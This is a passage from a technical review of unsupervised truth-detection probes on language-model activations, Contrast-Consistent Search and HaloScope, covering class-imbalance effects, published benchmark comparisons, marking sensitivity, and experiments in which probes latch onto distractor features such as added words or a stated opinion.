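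Normalisation creates a problem that the appendix doesn't discuss. In a batch of only "and" statements, the right answer to most questions would be "No", so subtracting the averages would remove much of the truth signal along with the signal from the answer word. Adding an equal number of "or" statements restores the balance. But a model might associate "or" with "Yes" for reasons unrelated to truth, and in this mixture that association would look the same as truth.

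The method also requires the model to work out whether compound statements are true and to represent this along the same direction as for simple statements. *CCS on compound sentences* tested this with the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. It generated 1,634 questions with simple answers from TruthfulQA, 1,591 with answers joined by "or" and 1,564 with answers joined by "and". Each set contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so this test of a label-free technique still used labels to balance its data.

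Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang applied this idea in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (2023), using the logic of conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. Labelling a few dozen questions is still usually easier. The questions can be as simple as "Is two plus two four?", provided the sign is the same for easy and hard questions. Another label-free option is to pick the sign that agrees more often with the model's own outputs. This works if the outputs are right more often than not, but fails when they are systematically false.

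### Why CCS needs balanced questions

Every contrast pair has one true and one false text, so a CCS dataset always contains equal numbers of each. The balance that matters is within the "Yes" texts and within the "No" texts, and we measure it by $\rho$, the share of "Yes" texts that are true.

A simple model shows why $\rho$ matters. (It is a back-of-the-envelope calculation rather than a published result.) Suppose that along the truth direction every true text sits at $a$ and every false text at $-a$. The average "Yes" text is then at

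$$\rho a - (1-\rho)a = (2\rho - 1)a.$$

Subtracting this average moves the true "Yes" texts to $2(1-\rho)a$ and the false ones to $-2\rho a$. Their variance is

$$\rho\,[2(1-\rho)a]^2 + (1-\rho)\,[2\rho a]^2 = 4\rho(1-\rho)a^2.$$

The values for the "No" texts have the opposite signs and the same variance. The variance is $a^2$, its maximum, when the questions are balanced, $0.36a^2$ at $\rho = 0.9$, and zero if "Yes" is always right. Mean subtraction is meant to remove the effect of the answer word, but it also removes much of the difference between true and false when "Yes" is usually right.

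This affects CCS in two ways. First, truth becomes less salient and therefore harder to find. Suppose another feature also differs within pairs and has half the variance that truth has when the questions are balanced. Truth's variance falls below that feature's once $\rho$ passes about 0.85. CRC-TPC would then select the wrong feature, and CCS might too, because its confidence loss also favours high variance. At $\rho = 0.9$, the texts in nine out of ten pairs are at only $\pm 0.2a$.

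The second effect is a misplaced cut-off, which lowers accuracy even if the method finds the truth direction exactly. CCS answers "Yes" when the "Yes" text lies further along the direction than the "No" text. Before mean subtraction, the "Yes" position minus the "No" position is $2a$ when "Yes" is right and $-2a$ when "No" is right. After subtraction at $\rho = 0.9$, these differences become $0.4a$ and $-3.6a$. Both still have the correct sign, but a little noise can push the difference below zero for many questions where "Yes" is right.

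The next table adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $2a$ to the differences and assumes that the probe uses the correct direction.

| Share of "Yes" texts that are true | Variance left along truth | Accuracy when "Yes" is right (%) | Accuracy when "No" is right (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $a^2$ | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 0.7 | $0.84a^2$ | 73 | 92 | 78 |
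| 0.8 | $0.64a^2$ | 66 | 95 | 71 |
| 0.9 | $0.36a^2$ | 58 | 96 | 62 |
| 0.99 | $0.04a^2$ | 51 | 98 | 51 |

At $\rho = 0.9$, the probe is right 62% of the time, while always answering "Yes" would be right 90% of the time. Training cannot correct the cut-off, because the probe's constant $b$ cancels out of the answer. A researcher who knows $\rho$ roughly can move the cut-off by hand. The AUROC of the differences is about 92% in every row, because subtracting the same amount from every difference doesn't change their order. A drop in AUROC would therefore suggest that CCS had found a worse direction.

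### Experiments with imbalanced questions

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a similar argument with diagrams. In its toy example, "Yes" is right for a third of the questions, and mean subtraction moves one pair to the wrong side, so accuracy falls to 66.7% even with the correct direction. This can happen without random noise if the distance between the two texts varies from pair to pair. For example, if the differences along truth were 3, −1 and −6, their average would be about −1.3. Subtracting it gives 4.3, 0.3 and −4.7. The second difference changes sign, so that question gets the wrong answer. According to the post, accuracy should be 50% in a dataset where "Yes" is always right.

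The post tests this on some of the models and datasets from the CCS paper, removing questions with one of the two answers until the dataset reaches the desired ratio. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy and AUROC both fell as the imbalance grew, considerably so at 20 to 80. On RTE, an inference dataset, the drop was smaller and became considerable at 10 to 90.

These results fit the simple model reasonably well, in which truth keeps 64% of its variance at a ratio of 20 to 80 and 36% at 10 to 90. The fall in AUROC on IMDB suggests that CCS found worse directions as well as misplacing the cut-off. Leaving out questions also shrinks the training set, but this is unlikely to matter much because CCS needs little data.

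Moderate imbalance therefore seems tolerable, and the post describes CCS as surprisingly robust on some datasets. Severe imbalance is more of a problem because it is common where label-free methods would be most useful. The post's example is the question of whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, to which the answer is hopefully almost always "No". Canavan and colleagues make a similar point about code, most of which is harmless, and include imbalanced training sets in their 2026 stress tests.

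A researcher can balance some datasets without knowing any answers. If each question offers two options in random order, "choice 1" will be right about half the time. For yes-no questions, the researcher can negate a random half, turning "Is this plan catastrophic?" into "Is this plan not catastrophic?" Negating a question flips its right answer, so $\rho$ becomes one half whatever it was before.

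Randomly negating the questions restores truth's variance, but it also introduces another feature that satisfies the CCS loss. Suppose 99% of the plans are harmless. Answering "No" to the original question or "Yes" to the negated one means saying that the plan is harmless. A probe that detected this claim would satisfy the loss on every pair and be right 99% of the time, yet it would miss every catastrophic plan. A probe that detected the opposite claim would do just as well with its sign flipped. The loss doesn't favor truth over this feature, so random negation doesn't guarantee that the probe can find the rare cases.

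### Why HaloScope needs mostly truthful answers

HaloScope depends on class balance in a different way, because it assumes most answers in the pool are truthful. Du and colleagues write that $\pi$, the share of hallucinated answers, can be moderately small in practice, but they don't analyze what happens when it is larger.

A similar calculation, also not from the literature, gives a rough answer. Suppose the top singular vector points along truth, and the averages of the two groups lie a distance $\delta$ apart along it. If the truthful average is at 0 and the hallucinated average is at $\delta$, the average of the whole pool is at $\pi\delta$. Centring then moves the truthful average to $-\pi\delta$ and the hallucinated average to $(1-\pi)\delta$.

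The membership score with $k = 1$ is the squared position of an answer. The average of a squared quantity equals its squared average plus its variance, so if $s^2$ is the variance within each group,

$$\text{average truthful score} = \pi^2\delta^2 + s^2, \qquad \text{average hallucinated score} = (1-\pi)^2\delta^2 + s^2.$$

The hallucinated answers score higher by $(1-2\pi)\delta^2$, which is positive when fewer than half of the answers are hallucinated, zero at exactly half and negative above that. For $\delta = 5$, the table shows how much the group averages contribute to the scores and how much the gap between the groups adds to the pool's variance.

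| $\pi$ | Truthful, $\pi^2\delta^2$ | Hallucinated, $(1-\pi)^2\delta^2$ | Variance due to the gap, $\pi(1-\pi)\delta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 22.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 3.1 | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.65 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

At $\pi = 0.2$, hallucinated answers score 16 and truthful answers score 1, the same ratio as in the earlier five-answer example. At $\pi = 0.8$ the scores are reversed, and HaloScope would train its classifier on guessed labels that are mostly wrong. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* found a reversal in a different embedding space that fits this pattern.

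The last column shows that HaloScope's two steps, finding a direction and squaring the projections, favor different class balances. The gap between the groups contributes most to the pool's variance at $\pi = 0.5$, so the top singular vector is most likely to point along truth there. But at that balance, squaring gives the two groups the same score. When hallucinations are rare, squaring separates the groups well, but the gap contributes little variance and the top vector may represent something else. In this model, HaloScope works best when hallucinations are a sizeable minority.

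This calculation assumes that both groups have the same spread, which may well be false. There are usually more ways for an answer to be wrong than right, so hallucinated answers might be more scattered. If the variances are $s_H^2$ for hallucinated answers and $s_T^2$ for truthful ones, the hallucinated answers score higher on average whenever

$$s_H^2 - s_T^2 > (2\pi - 1)\delta^2.$$

At $\pi = 0.7$ and $\delta = 5$, the variance of the hallucinated answers would have to exceed that of the truthful answers by more than 10 for the score to have the right sign. Extra spread could therefore correct the sign even when most answers are wrong, and at $\pi = 0.5$ any extra spread is enough. But if a model tends to give the same kind of evasive or generic answer when it is wrong, the hallucinated answers could be the less scattered group, and the score could have the wrong sign even when they are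 a minority.

The hallucination rates would show which case applies, but Du and colleagues don't report them for any of their datasets. The rates also depend on how the answers are graded, since a stricter BLEURT cut-off would raise $\pi$ for the same answers.

A hallucination rate below one half is plausible for questions that come with a passage containing the answer. It is less plausible for OPT-6.7b on TriviaQA, where a small model has to answer from memory and probably gets most questions wrong. HaloScope still reached an AUROC of 72.36% there. If most of those answers were wrong, and the truthful and hallucinated answers were equally spread out, the score should have been reversed. The hallucinated answers may have been more scattered, choosing settings with the validation labels may have prevented a reversal, or the top vectors may have captured something other than the gap between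 the groups.

A researcher who has labelled 100 answers for validation can use the share of hallucinated answers among them to estimate $\pi$ to within about 10 percentage points. They can also check whether the membership score has the right sign by comparing its average for hallucinated and truthful answers. This check is most important when the estimate of $\pi$ is near or above one half.

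## Contrast-consistent search and HaloScope on the same data

CCS and HaloScope both look for truth in a language model's activations, but they start from different data and make different assumptions about it.

| | CCS | HaloScope |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Yes-no questions, each completed with both answers | Questions, each with one answer the model generated |
| Source of the signal | The difference between the two activations in a pair | The distance of each activation from the pool's average |
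| Structural assumption | Exactly one answer in each pair is right, and the model represents the two as opposites | Hallucinated answers lie farther from the average than truthful ones |
| What must dominate the variance | Truth, among the features that differ within pairs | The gap between truthful and hallucinated answers, among all features that differ across the pool |
| Output | A probability that "Yes" is right, with the sign left open | A score between 0 and 1, where high means probably truthful |
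| Cost at test time | Two texts per question and a linear probe | One text per answer and a small network |
| Questions it can handle | Questions with two candidate answers, one of them right | Any question the model has answered, if the pool contains similar ones |

The biggest difference is that HaloScope needs truth to dominate the variance across single answers, while contrast-consistent search needs it to dominate only the variance of the differences within contrast pairs. Suppose each activation has two unrelated numbers. One tracks the question's subject and is −3, 0 or 3 equally often, and the other is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. Both texts in a contrast pair have the same subject, so subtracting one activation from the other leaves only truth. In a pool of single answers, the subject has a variance of 6 and truth has a variance of at most 1, so HaloScope's top singular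 vector points along the subject. Adding truth as a second vector barely helps, because after weighting by singular values the subject still contributes at least 14 times as much to the scores. HaloScope would then treat answers about unusual subjects as hallucinated.

This suggests that CCS has the easier task whenever pairs are available. But the subtraction also discards information that HaloScope can use, such as the subject of the question. If a model tends to get questions about unusual subjects wrong, the subject helps to predict whether its answer is correct.

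Both methods run quickly. Li and colleagues timed them on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. HaloScope took 4.8 seconds on average and CCS took 18.7, including training. CCS probably took longer because it fits ten probes. Most detectors that generate five extra answers per question took more than 430 seconds.

### The comparison in the HaloScope paper

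Du and colleagues compared two versions of CCS with HaloScope. The first, called CCS, learns from human-written answers, while the second, CCS*, learns from the same generated answers as HaloScope. They tested all three methods on the same held-out answers.

| Model and dataset | CCS (AUROC, %) | CCS* (%) | HaloScope (%) | HaloScope's lead over CCS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b, TruthfulQA | 61.27 | 67.95 | 78.64 | 10.7 |
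| LLaMA-2-7b, TriviaQA | 60.73 | 63.61 | 77.40 | 13.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, CoQA | 50.22 | 51.32 | 76.42 | 25.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, TyDiQA-GP | 75.49 | 80.38 | 94.04 | 13.7 |
| OPT-6.7b, TruthfulQA | 60.27 | 63.91 | 73.17 | 9.3 |
| OPT-6.7b, TriviaQA | 51.11 | 53.89 | 72.36 | 18.5 |
| OPT-6.7b, CoQA | 53.09 | 57.95 | 77.64 | 19.7 |
| OPT-6.7b, TyDiQA-GP | 65.73 | 64.62 | 80.98 | 16.4 |

HaloScope scores highest in every row, by at least 9 points. With LLaMA-2-7b, CCS* ranked second to HaloScope on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP but was close to chance on CoQA. The 10.69-point improvement that Du and colleagues highlight in their introduction is HaloScope's lead over CCS*.

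HaloScope also beat CCS* in the paper's other checks on LLaMA-2-7b. With a different random split of the data, it led by 11 points on TruthfulQA and 15 on TyDiQA-GP. With ROUGE-L used to judge which answers were correct, it led by 14 points on both. For OPT, the choice of activation location apparently relied on test scores, but HaloScope would still lead by 5 points on TruthfulQA and 11 on TyDiQA-GP if it read the layer output instead.

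The gain from training CCS on generated answers is less stable. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b, it was 6.7 points on the original split but only 1.5 on the other, and on TyDiQA-GP with OPT the change made CCS slightly worse. Du and colleagues take the gain as evidence that generated answers are important for detecting hallucinations, but their results support this less firmly than they support HaloScope's lead.

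HaloScope's lead also shrinks on other kinds of text. On sentences from biographical articles written by a language model, CCS* reached 76.79% and HaloScope 79.37%. On the model's summaries of documents, they reached 71.36% and 75.84%. The biography test set has only about 480 sentences, so the 2.6-point lead could easily be due to chance. The biographical sentences are complete statements, which are much easier to negate than short answers to questions, so CCS might be expected to do better on them.

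### Using CCS* to guess the labels

HaloScope's lead could come from its membership score or from the classifier it trains afterwards. To separate the two, Du and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on labels guessed with CCS*, choosing the threshold and other key settings on the same validation answers.

| Method, with LLaMA-2-7b | TruthfulQA (%) | TyDiQA-GP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCS* alone | 67.95 | 80.38 |
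| Classifier trained on guesses from CCS* | 69.13 | 82.83 |
| HaloScope | 78.64 | 94.04 |

The classifier adds 1.2 points to CCS* on TruthfulQA and 2.5 on TyDiQA-GP. HaloScope remains 9.5 and 11.2 points ahead, so most of its lead comes from better guesses. This is the most informative part of the comparison because CCS* gets the same classifier and a similar chance to benefit from the validation labels. The comparison still can't correct for any problems in how CCS* produced its guesses, such as badly chosen pairs or an unsuitable layer.

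### Whether the comparison was fair to CCS

Burns and colleagues designed CCS for questions with two candidate answers, but an open-ended question has no natural second answer. Du and colleagues describe CCS as giving a statement and its negation opposite truth values, but they don't explain how they formed pairs from free-form answers. There are at least three ways to form such pairs, each with its own problem.

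One way is to add a question such as "Is this answer correct?" to each answer and complete it with "Yes" and "No". Exactly one completion is then right, as CCS requires. But "Yes" is right only when the model's answer is right, so the pairs are imbalanced unless half of the answers are hallucinated. In the simple model from the previous section, if 20% of the answers are hallucinated, CCS removes about a third of the variance along the truth direction when it subtracts the averages.

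Another option is to pair the generated answer with a different answer, but both may be wrong. TruthfulQA lists right and wrong answers, which could help, but most question-answering datasets list only right ones.

The remaining option is to negate the answer. A bare answer such as "Paris" has to be made into a full sentence first, and the negated sentence may be phrased quite differently from anything the model would generate.

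The comparison also depends on how CCS scored the test answers. If it used both halves of a pair, everything the halves share cancels out, including the model's familiarity with the question. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* found that this familiarity can be very informative. HaloScope keeps that information, so it could beat CCS without being any better at judging the answer. If CCS scored each answer on its own, it lost the cancellation that makes pairs useful.

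The two methods were also tuned differently. Du and colleagues chose HaloScope's layer with validation labels, while CCS uses the last layer by default. HaloScope's AUROC fell after the middle layers, so if CCS ran with its default, some of the gap comes from the choice of layer. This could matter a lot on CoQA, where HaloScope's 76% shows that the activations at its chosen layer contain a usable signal.

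However, someone probably used labels to set the sign of the CCS probes. A probe trained without labels is as likely to come out reversed as not, yet all 16 CCS and CCS* scores in the main comparison are above 50%, while several other detectors score below 50%.

Finally, the test comes from the paper that introduced HaloScope. This is normal for a new method, but researchers usually understand their own method better than its rivals and spend more time getting it to work.

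Testing on contrast pairs, the data CCS is designed for, would be just as unfair to HaloScope. Pooling both halves of every pair makes exactly half of the texts false. With equal numbers of true and false texts, HaloScope's squared score is the same on average for both groups unless one group is more spread out than the other. None of the comparisons covered here includes this test.

The 2024 results are therefore decent evidence that someone with many open-ended answers and 100 labels should choose HaloScope over CCS with default settings, but weak evidence about whether distance from the average is a better sign of truth than consistency between opposite answers.

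### How much depends on the marking

All these scores also depend on how the researchers decided which answers were hallucinated. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Illusion of Progress* how much this can matter. They generated answers to three question sets with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and marked them in two ways. One used ROUGE-L to count an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. The other used GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to judge whether the answer meant the same thing as the reference.

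They first compared both markers' judgments with people's on 200 of Mistral's answers. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.72 for agreement and ROUGE-L scored 0.14, where 1 is perfect. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two markers disagreed, so ROUGE-L would score higher on ordinary answers, but it gets many of the difficult ones wrong.

Changing the marker lowered many detectors' scores. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's tokens were, had the largest drop. With Mistral on NQ-Open, its AUROC fell from 85.2% to 58.4%. Janiak and colleagues call this a 45.9% drop, but they divide the 26.8-point difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31.5%. Some detectors' scores barely changed. For example, semantic entropy with Llama rose from 75.1% to 76.0% on average.

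These figures don't apply directly to CCS or HaloScope, because Janiak and colleagues tested neither. They tested perplexity, two entropy measures and three detectors based on hidden states. They also didn't test BLEURT, the trained similarity measure used for HaloScope's main results. They did test BERTScore, which also uses a trained language model to compare texts, and it matched GPT-4o-mini's judgments less well than ROUGE-L did. A trained measure is not necessarily more reliable, so it would be worth marking HaloScope's original answers again with a stronger judge.

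HaloScope's own results show that the marking affects the ranking. The table compares Du and colleagues' scores for LLaMA-2-7b on TruthfulQA under each marker.

| Detector | BLEURT (%) | ROUGE-L (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 78.64 | 74.16 |
| CCS* | 67.95 | 60.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.17 | 47.01 |
| CCS | 61.27 | 59.07 |
| Perplexity | 56.77 | 42.62 |
| Lexical similarity | 55.69 | 67.78 |
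| EigenScore | 51.93 | 67.31 |

HaloScope still ranks first, and its lead over CCS* grows. But lexical similarity, which measures how much the wording of sampled answers overlaps, gains 12 points and becomes second-best, and HaloScope's lead over the next-best detector falls from 10.7 points to 6.4. HaloScope's ranking above CCS therefore seems robust to how answers are marked, but the size of its lead over the next-best detector does not.

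Janiak and colleagues also found that answer length is a surprisingly good detector, because incorrect answers tended to be longer. With GPT-4o-mini as the marker and five worked examples in the prompt, these were the average scores over the three question sets:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B (AUROC, %) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 67.1 | 69.3 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 72.1 | 71.3 |
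| EigenScore | 74.7 | 69.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 77.3 | 73.2 |

EigenScore measures how much the activations of sampled answers vary, but its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. HaloScope also measures variation in activations, so it could correlate with length too. Du and colleagues don't report a length baseline. Computing one takes almost no effort, and anyone who runs HaloScope on a new pool should do so before attributing its results to the activations.

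### Both methods in OpenHalDet

OpenHalDet gives a second direct comparison. Li and colleagues ran both methods on the same generated answers. They used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers and left out abstentions. The 17 datasets include question answering, mathematics, code, summaries and tool use.

Both methods differ from the originals. This version of HaloScope averages the activations over the answer's tokens, reads the last layer by default, and leaves out the singular-value weights. It also uses the correctness labels of the training answers (60% of each dataset) to choose how many principal components to keep (up to 15), whether a high or a low score means hallucinated, and which of 17 thresholds to use. A logistic regression then learns from the labels guessed with these settings. Although the true labels are used only to choose settings, this is still far more supervision than the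 original HaloScope's 100 validation answers.

The CCS version keeps the original loss and the ten random starts, and uses the training labels to set the sign. Li and colleagues don't describe the two texts in each pair or mention subtracting the average of each half. Without that subtraction, a CCS probe can end up detecting only the answer word and score near chance.

The next table gives the results for the two Qwen3 models. The labelled classifier is a small network that also reads the last layer by default.

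| Dataset | Qwen3-8B: CCS (AUROC, %) | Qwen3-8B: HaloScope | Qwen3-8B: labelled classifier | Qwen3-14B: CCS | Qwen3-14B: HaloScope | Qwen3-14B: labelled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65.8 | 59.4 | 85.4 | 66.9 | 54.0 | 86.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 60.5 | 61.0 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 56.1 | 75.1 |
| CoQA | 50.5 | 51.0 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 73.0 |
| Mean, 8 question-answering sets | 58.2 | 59.2 | 80.9 | 61.7 | 56.6 | 74.0 |
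| Mean, all 17 sets | 60.3 | 58.5 | 75.7 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 73.3 |

On TriviaQA, HaloScope beat CCS* by 14 and 18 points in 2024, but it is now 6 and 13 points behind CCS. Over all 17 datasets, CCS is slightly ahead on both models.

CCS's lead over HaloScope on Qwen3-8B is unreliable because it comes mostly from one dataset, HotpotQA, where CCS scored 82.8% and HaloScope 59.4%. Without HotpotQA, the gap between their average scores falls from 1.7 points to 0.4. The HotpotQA test set for this model also seems to be tiny, since nearly every detector's score on it is a multiple of 1/64, as would happen if there were only 64 ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. CCS's lead is more consistent on Qwen3-14B, where it scored higher than HaloScope on 11 datasets, lower on five and the same on one.

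HaloScope scored higher than CCS on the Llama models. It averaged 61.4% on both the 8B and 3B models, while CCS averaged 57.4% and 56.7% respectively. However, HaloScope's scores for these two models are identical to two decimal places on nine of the 17 datasets. That looks like a copying error, so the Qwen3 results are more trustworthy. On seven datasets with a 70B Llama model, HaloScope averaged 60.7% and CCS averaged 59.9%.

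Both methods did badly, so it makes little sense to pick a winner. Perplexity, which needs only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, averaged 64.8% on Qwen3-8B and 68.6% on Qwen3-14B, well above both methods. Even the scores near 60% are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the test set to choose each detector's direction, so nothing can score below 50%. Under this rule, a useless detector would average about 54% on the 154 TruthfulQA test answers for the 3B model and almost 59% on the 33 answers in HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

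Averaged over all 17 datasets, the labelled classifier scored about 17 points higher than HaloScope on Qwen3-8B and 15 points higher on Qwen3-14B, using activations from the same layer by default. Correctness therefore seems to be readable from those activations without being among the features that vary most. Du and colleagues' original method can partly avoid this problem by using labels to pick a layer where hallucinations stand out. The OpenHalDet version has many more labels but doesn't use them to choose a layer, which may well be the main reason it does worse.

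### HaloScope in SPANUQ

HaloScope scored much higher in a later benchmark. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, report an AUROC of 83.4% on Qwen3-14B and 82.8% on Qwen3-8B, compared with question-answering averages of 56.6% and 59.2% on the same models in OpenHalDet. In the later benchmark, its scores on two other Qwen3 models were similar, and it reached 77.6% on Mistral-7B. The benchmark did not include CCS.

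One reason for the difference is that the benchmark measures whether the model is consistent, without checking the facts. Zhang and colleagues split each answer into claims and generated 20 more answers to the same question. A language model then judged whether each new answer supported or contradicted each claim. A claim counts as uncertain if at least half of the new answers that address it contradict it.

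Consistency and correctness largely overlap. Five people checked 2,000 claims against outside sources, and their verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 89% of the time. But 22% of the claims labelled uncertain were true, and 9% of those labelled certain were false. The false claims labelled certain include errors that the model repeats in every sample, which a user most needs a detector to catch.

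The method is also different. Zhang and colleagues describe their HaloScope as principal component analysis followed by logistic regression on last-layer activations. They average the activations over tokens and train on about 17,000 answers. They don't mention a membership score or say which labels they trained the logistic regression on. If they used the benchmark's own labels, their HaloScope is a supervised classifier on compressed activations, and a score of 83% is unsurprising. For comparison, a small network trained on labels and given each claim's exact start and end reached 88.1% on Qwen3-14B.

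This version gives each answer a single score, which Zhang and colleagues copied to all of the answer's claims (about 15 on average), so it cannot separate a true claim from a false one in the same answer. Its 83% comes entirely from telling more reliable answers from less reliable ones. Du and colleagues built HaloScope to do something close to this, but we don't know where the labels came from, so we can't count the result as evidence that HaloScope works without labels.

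## Why a recovered direction may track something other than truth

A direction can separate right answers from wrong ones on a benchmark without representing truth. If a dataset contains only well-known facts, the true statements are also the ones most people believe, so a score on that dataset can't show whether the direction tracks truth or common belief. This is an identification problem, because several features fit the data and the training objective equally well. Probes trained with labels have the problem too, but the labels exclude any feature that doesn't match them. CCS and HaloScope have to exclude such features by other means.

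### Any yes-no feature can minimise the CCS loss

The case for CCS is that truth is consistent across a contrast pair and that few other features are. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss itself doesn't single out truth in this way. Their first theorem takes any feature $h$ that assigns each question $q$ a 0 or a 1. It could be the right answer, whether the question mentions an animal, or a separate coin toss for each question. Now take a probe that outputs

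$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

This probe has the lowest possible loss, and the proof takes one line:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

The confidence loss is zero because one of $h(q)$ and $1-h(q)$ is always 0. The probe's averaged answer is $h(q)$. For 100 questions there are $2^{100}$ such features, and all of them minimize the loss.

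A real probe ends in a sigmoid, so its outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1 and its loss never quite reaches zero. The second theorem covers this case. It starts from any probe $p$ and any yes-no feature $g$, and builds a new probe $p'$ that has the same loss as $p$ but answers $g(q)$ to every question. Wherever the answer of $p$ already matches $g$, the new probe keeps both outputs. Wherever it doesn't, the new probe replaces each output with 1 minus that output. In symbols,

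$$p'(x) = p(x) \oplus \big[f_p(q) \oplus g(q)\big], \qquad a \oplus b = (1-a)\,b + (1-b)\,a,$$

where $f_p(q)$ is the answer that $p$ gives, as a 0 or a 1.

In the earlier worked pair, $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$. Flipping both outputs gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from 0.85 to 0.15. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, and the symmetric confidence loss is also unchanged. The theorem needs the symmetric loss. Under the original loss, the same flip would lower the total from 0.05 to 0.02, because that loss favours low probabilities.

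Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems prove only that such probes exist, not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. The probe that CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser. The theorems therefore remove one argument for CCS, that its loss picks out truth, but leave open whether it finds truth in practice.

### What a linear probe can fit

Even a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of the training texts when activations have more dimensions than there are texts. With $n$ contrast pairs there are $2n$ texts, and choosing a value of $\theta \cdot x$ for each one gives $2n$ linear equations in the $d$ weights of $\theta$. If the activations are linearly independent, which is typical when $d$ is larger than $2n$, these equations have a solution whatever values we choose. So for any labelling, we can choose a large positive value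 for each text labelled true and a large negative value for each text labelled false, and the sigmoid turns these into probabilities near 1 and 0.

Mean subtraction restricts the choice slightly, because the values for the "Yes" texts must then sum to zero, as must those for the "No" texts. If the labelling answers "Yes" to $k$ of the $n$ questions, the "Yes" texts of those questions can have the value $c(n-k)$, the other "Yes" texts $-ck$, and every "No" text the opposite of its partner's value. Both sums are then zero, and the loss approaches zero as $c$ grows. This works for every labelling except the two that give all questions the same answer, which mean subtraction is meant to exclude. For Llama-2-7b, with 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe could fit almost any labelling of about 2,000 pairs.

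Most of these labellings are harmless because they are random and do not generalise to new questions, so the usual safeguards against overfitting detect a probe that has fitted one. Those safeguards do not detect a probe that tracks a real feature other than truth, such as a question's topic or the opinion of someone in the prompt, because that probe also generalises well to new questions.

### Banana and Shed

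Farquhar and colleagues tested whether unsupervised methods find such features in practice. They used T5-11B, its instruction-tuned version T5-FLAN-XXL, and Chinchilla-70B, a much larger model that generates text from left to right. They ran CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means, which here sorts the differences within pairs into two clusters, on each model. Untrained probes served as a floor and logistic regression with labels as a ceiling. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and compared a normal prompt with a modified one.

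The first modification added a meaningless word to the prompts. Each film review had a pair of texts asking about its sentiment, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla with the normal prompt, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% with the extra words. CRC-TPC and k-means instead separated Banana from Shed with high accuracy. CCS gave mixed results, but many of its seeds separated the two words perfectly.

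This may seem impossible, since both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts the same probability and have a high consistency loss. The probe in the first theorem avoids this by combining the final word with the answer word:

| Answer word | Final word | Probe output |
|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | 1 |
| negative | Banana | 0 |
| positive | Shed | 0 |
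| negative | Shed | 1 |

The outputs within each pair sum to one. Mean subtraction doesn't remove the combination either, because its average is the same over the "positive" texts as over the "negative" ones. Any similar normalisation that did remove it would risk removing the correct answer too. The correct answer is the same kind of combination, because "positive" is right for one set of reviews and "negative" for the other.

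A linear probe cannot compute this combination from one direction for the answer word and another for the final word, so Chinchilla's activations must contain a further direction for the combination itself. CRC-TPC found the split too, and it can only pick a direction along which the differences vary a lot. This suggests that CCS was not merely fitting noise, the problem described in the previous section. The result also shows that a word shared by the two texts cancels out in the subtraction only if it affects both activations in the same way.

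The effect depended on the model and dataset. On BoolQ, Chinchilla followed roughly the same pattern, although its accuracy was unimpressive even with the normal prompt. On DBpedia, the top component of the differences still tracked the right answer and the second tracked the extra word, so CRC-TPC and k-means did well, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the word. T5-11B behaved much like Chinchilla on IMDb and BoolQ, with lower accuracy. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, though CCS still found the words with some seeds. This fits the explanation that these methods find whatever is most prominent, since instruction tuning may well make the right answer more prominent.

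### Alice's stated opinion

Examples in real datasets rarely end in "Banana", so the second experiment used a more realistic distractor. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, it gave Alice's opinion, "positive" or "negative", which the researchers chose at random. It then included the question "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

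On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. This time nearly all CCS seeds agreed. A plot of the top three components showed two main groups, one for each opinion Alice could express, with smaller groups inside them for the review's true sentiment. The activations still contained the right answer, but it was no longer the most prominent feature. The problem appeared at every layer the researchers checked. Stating Alice's opinion once was enough to cause it in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions, such as "It's clearly positive."

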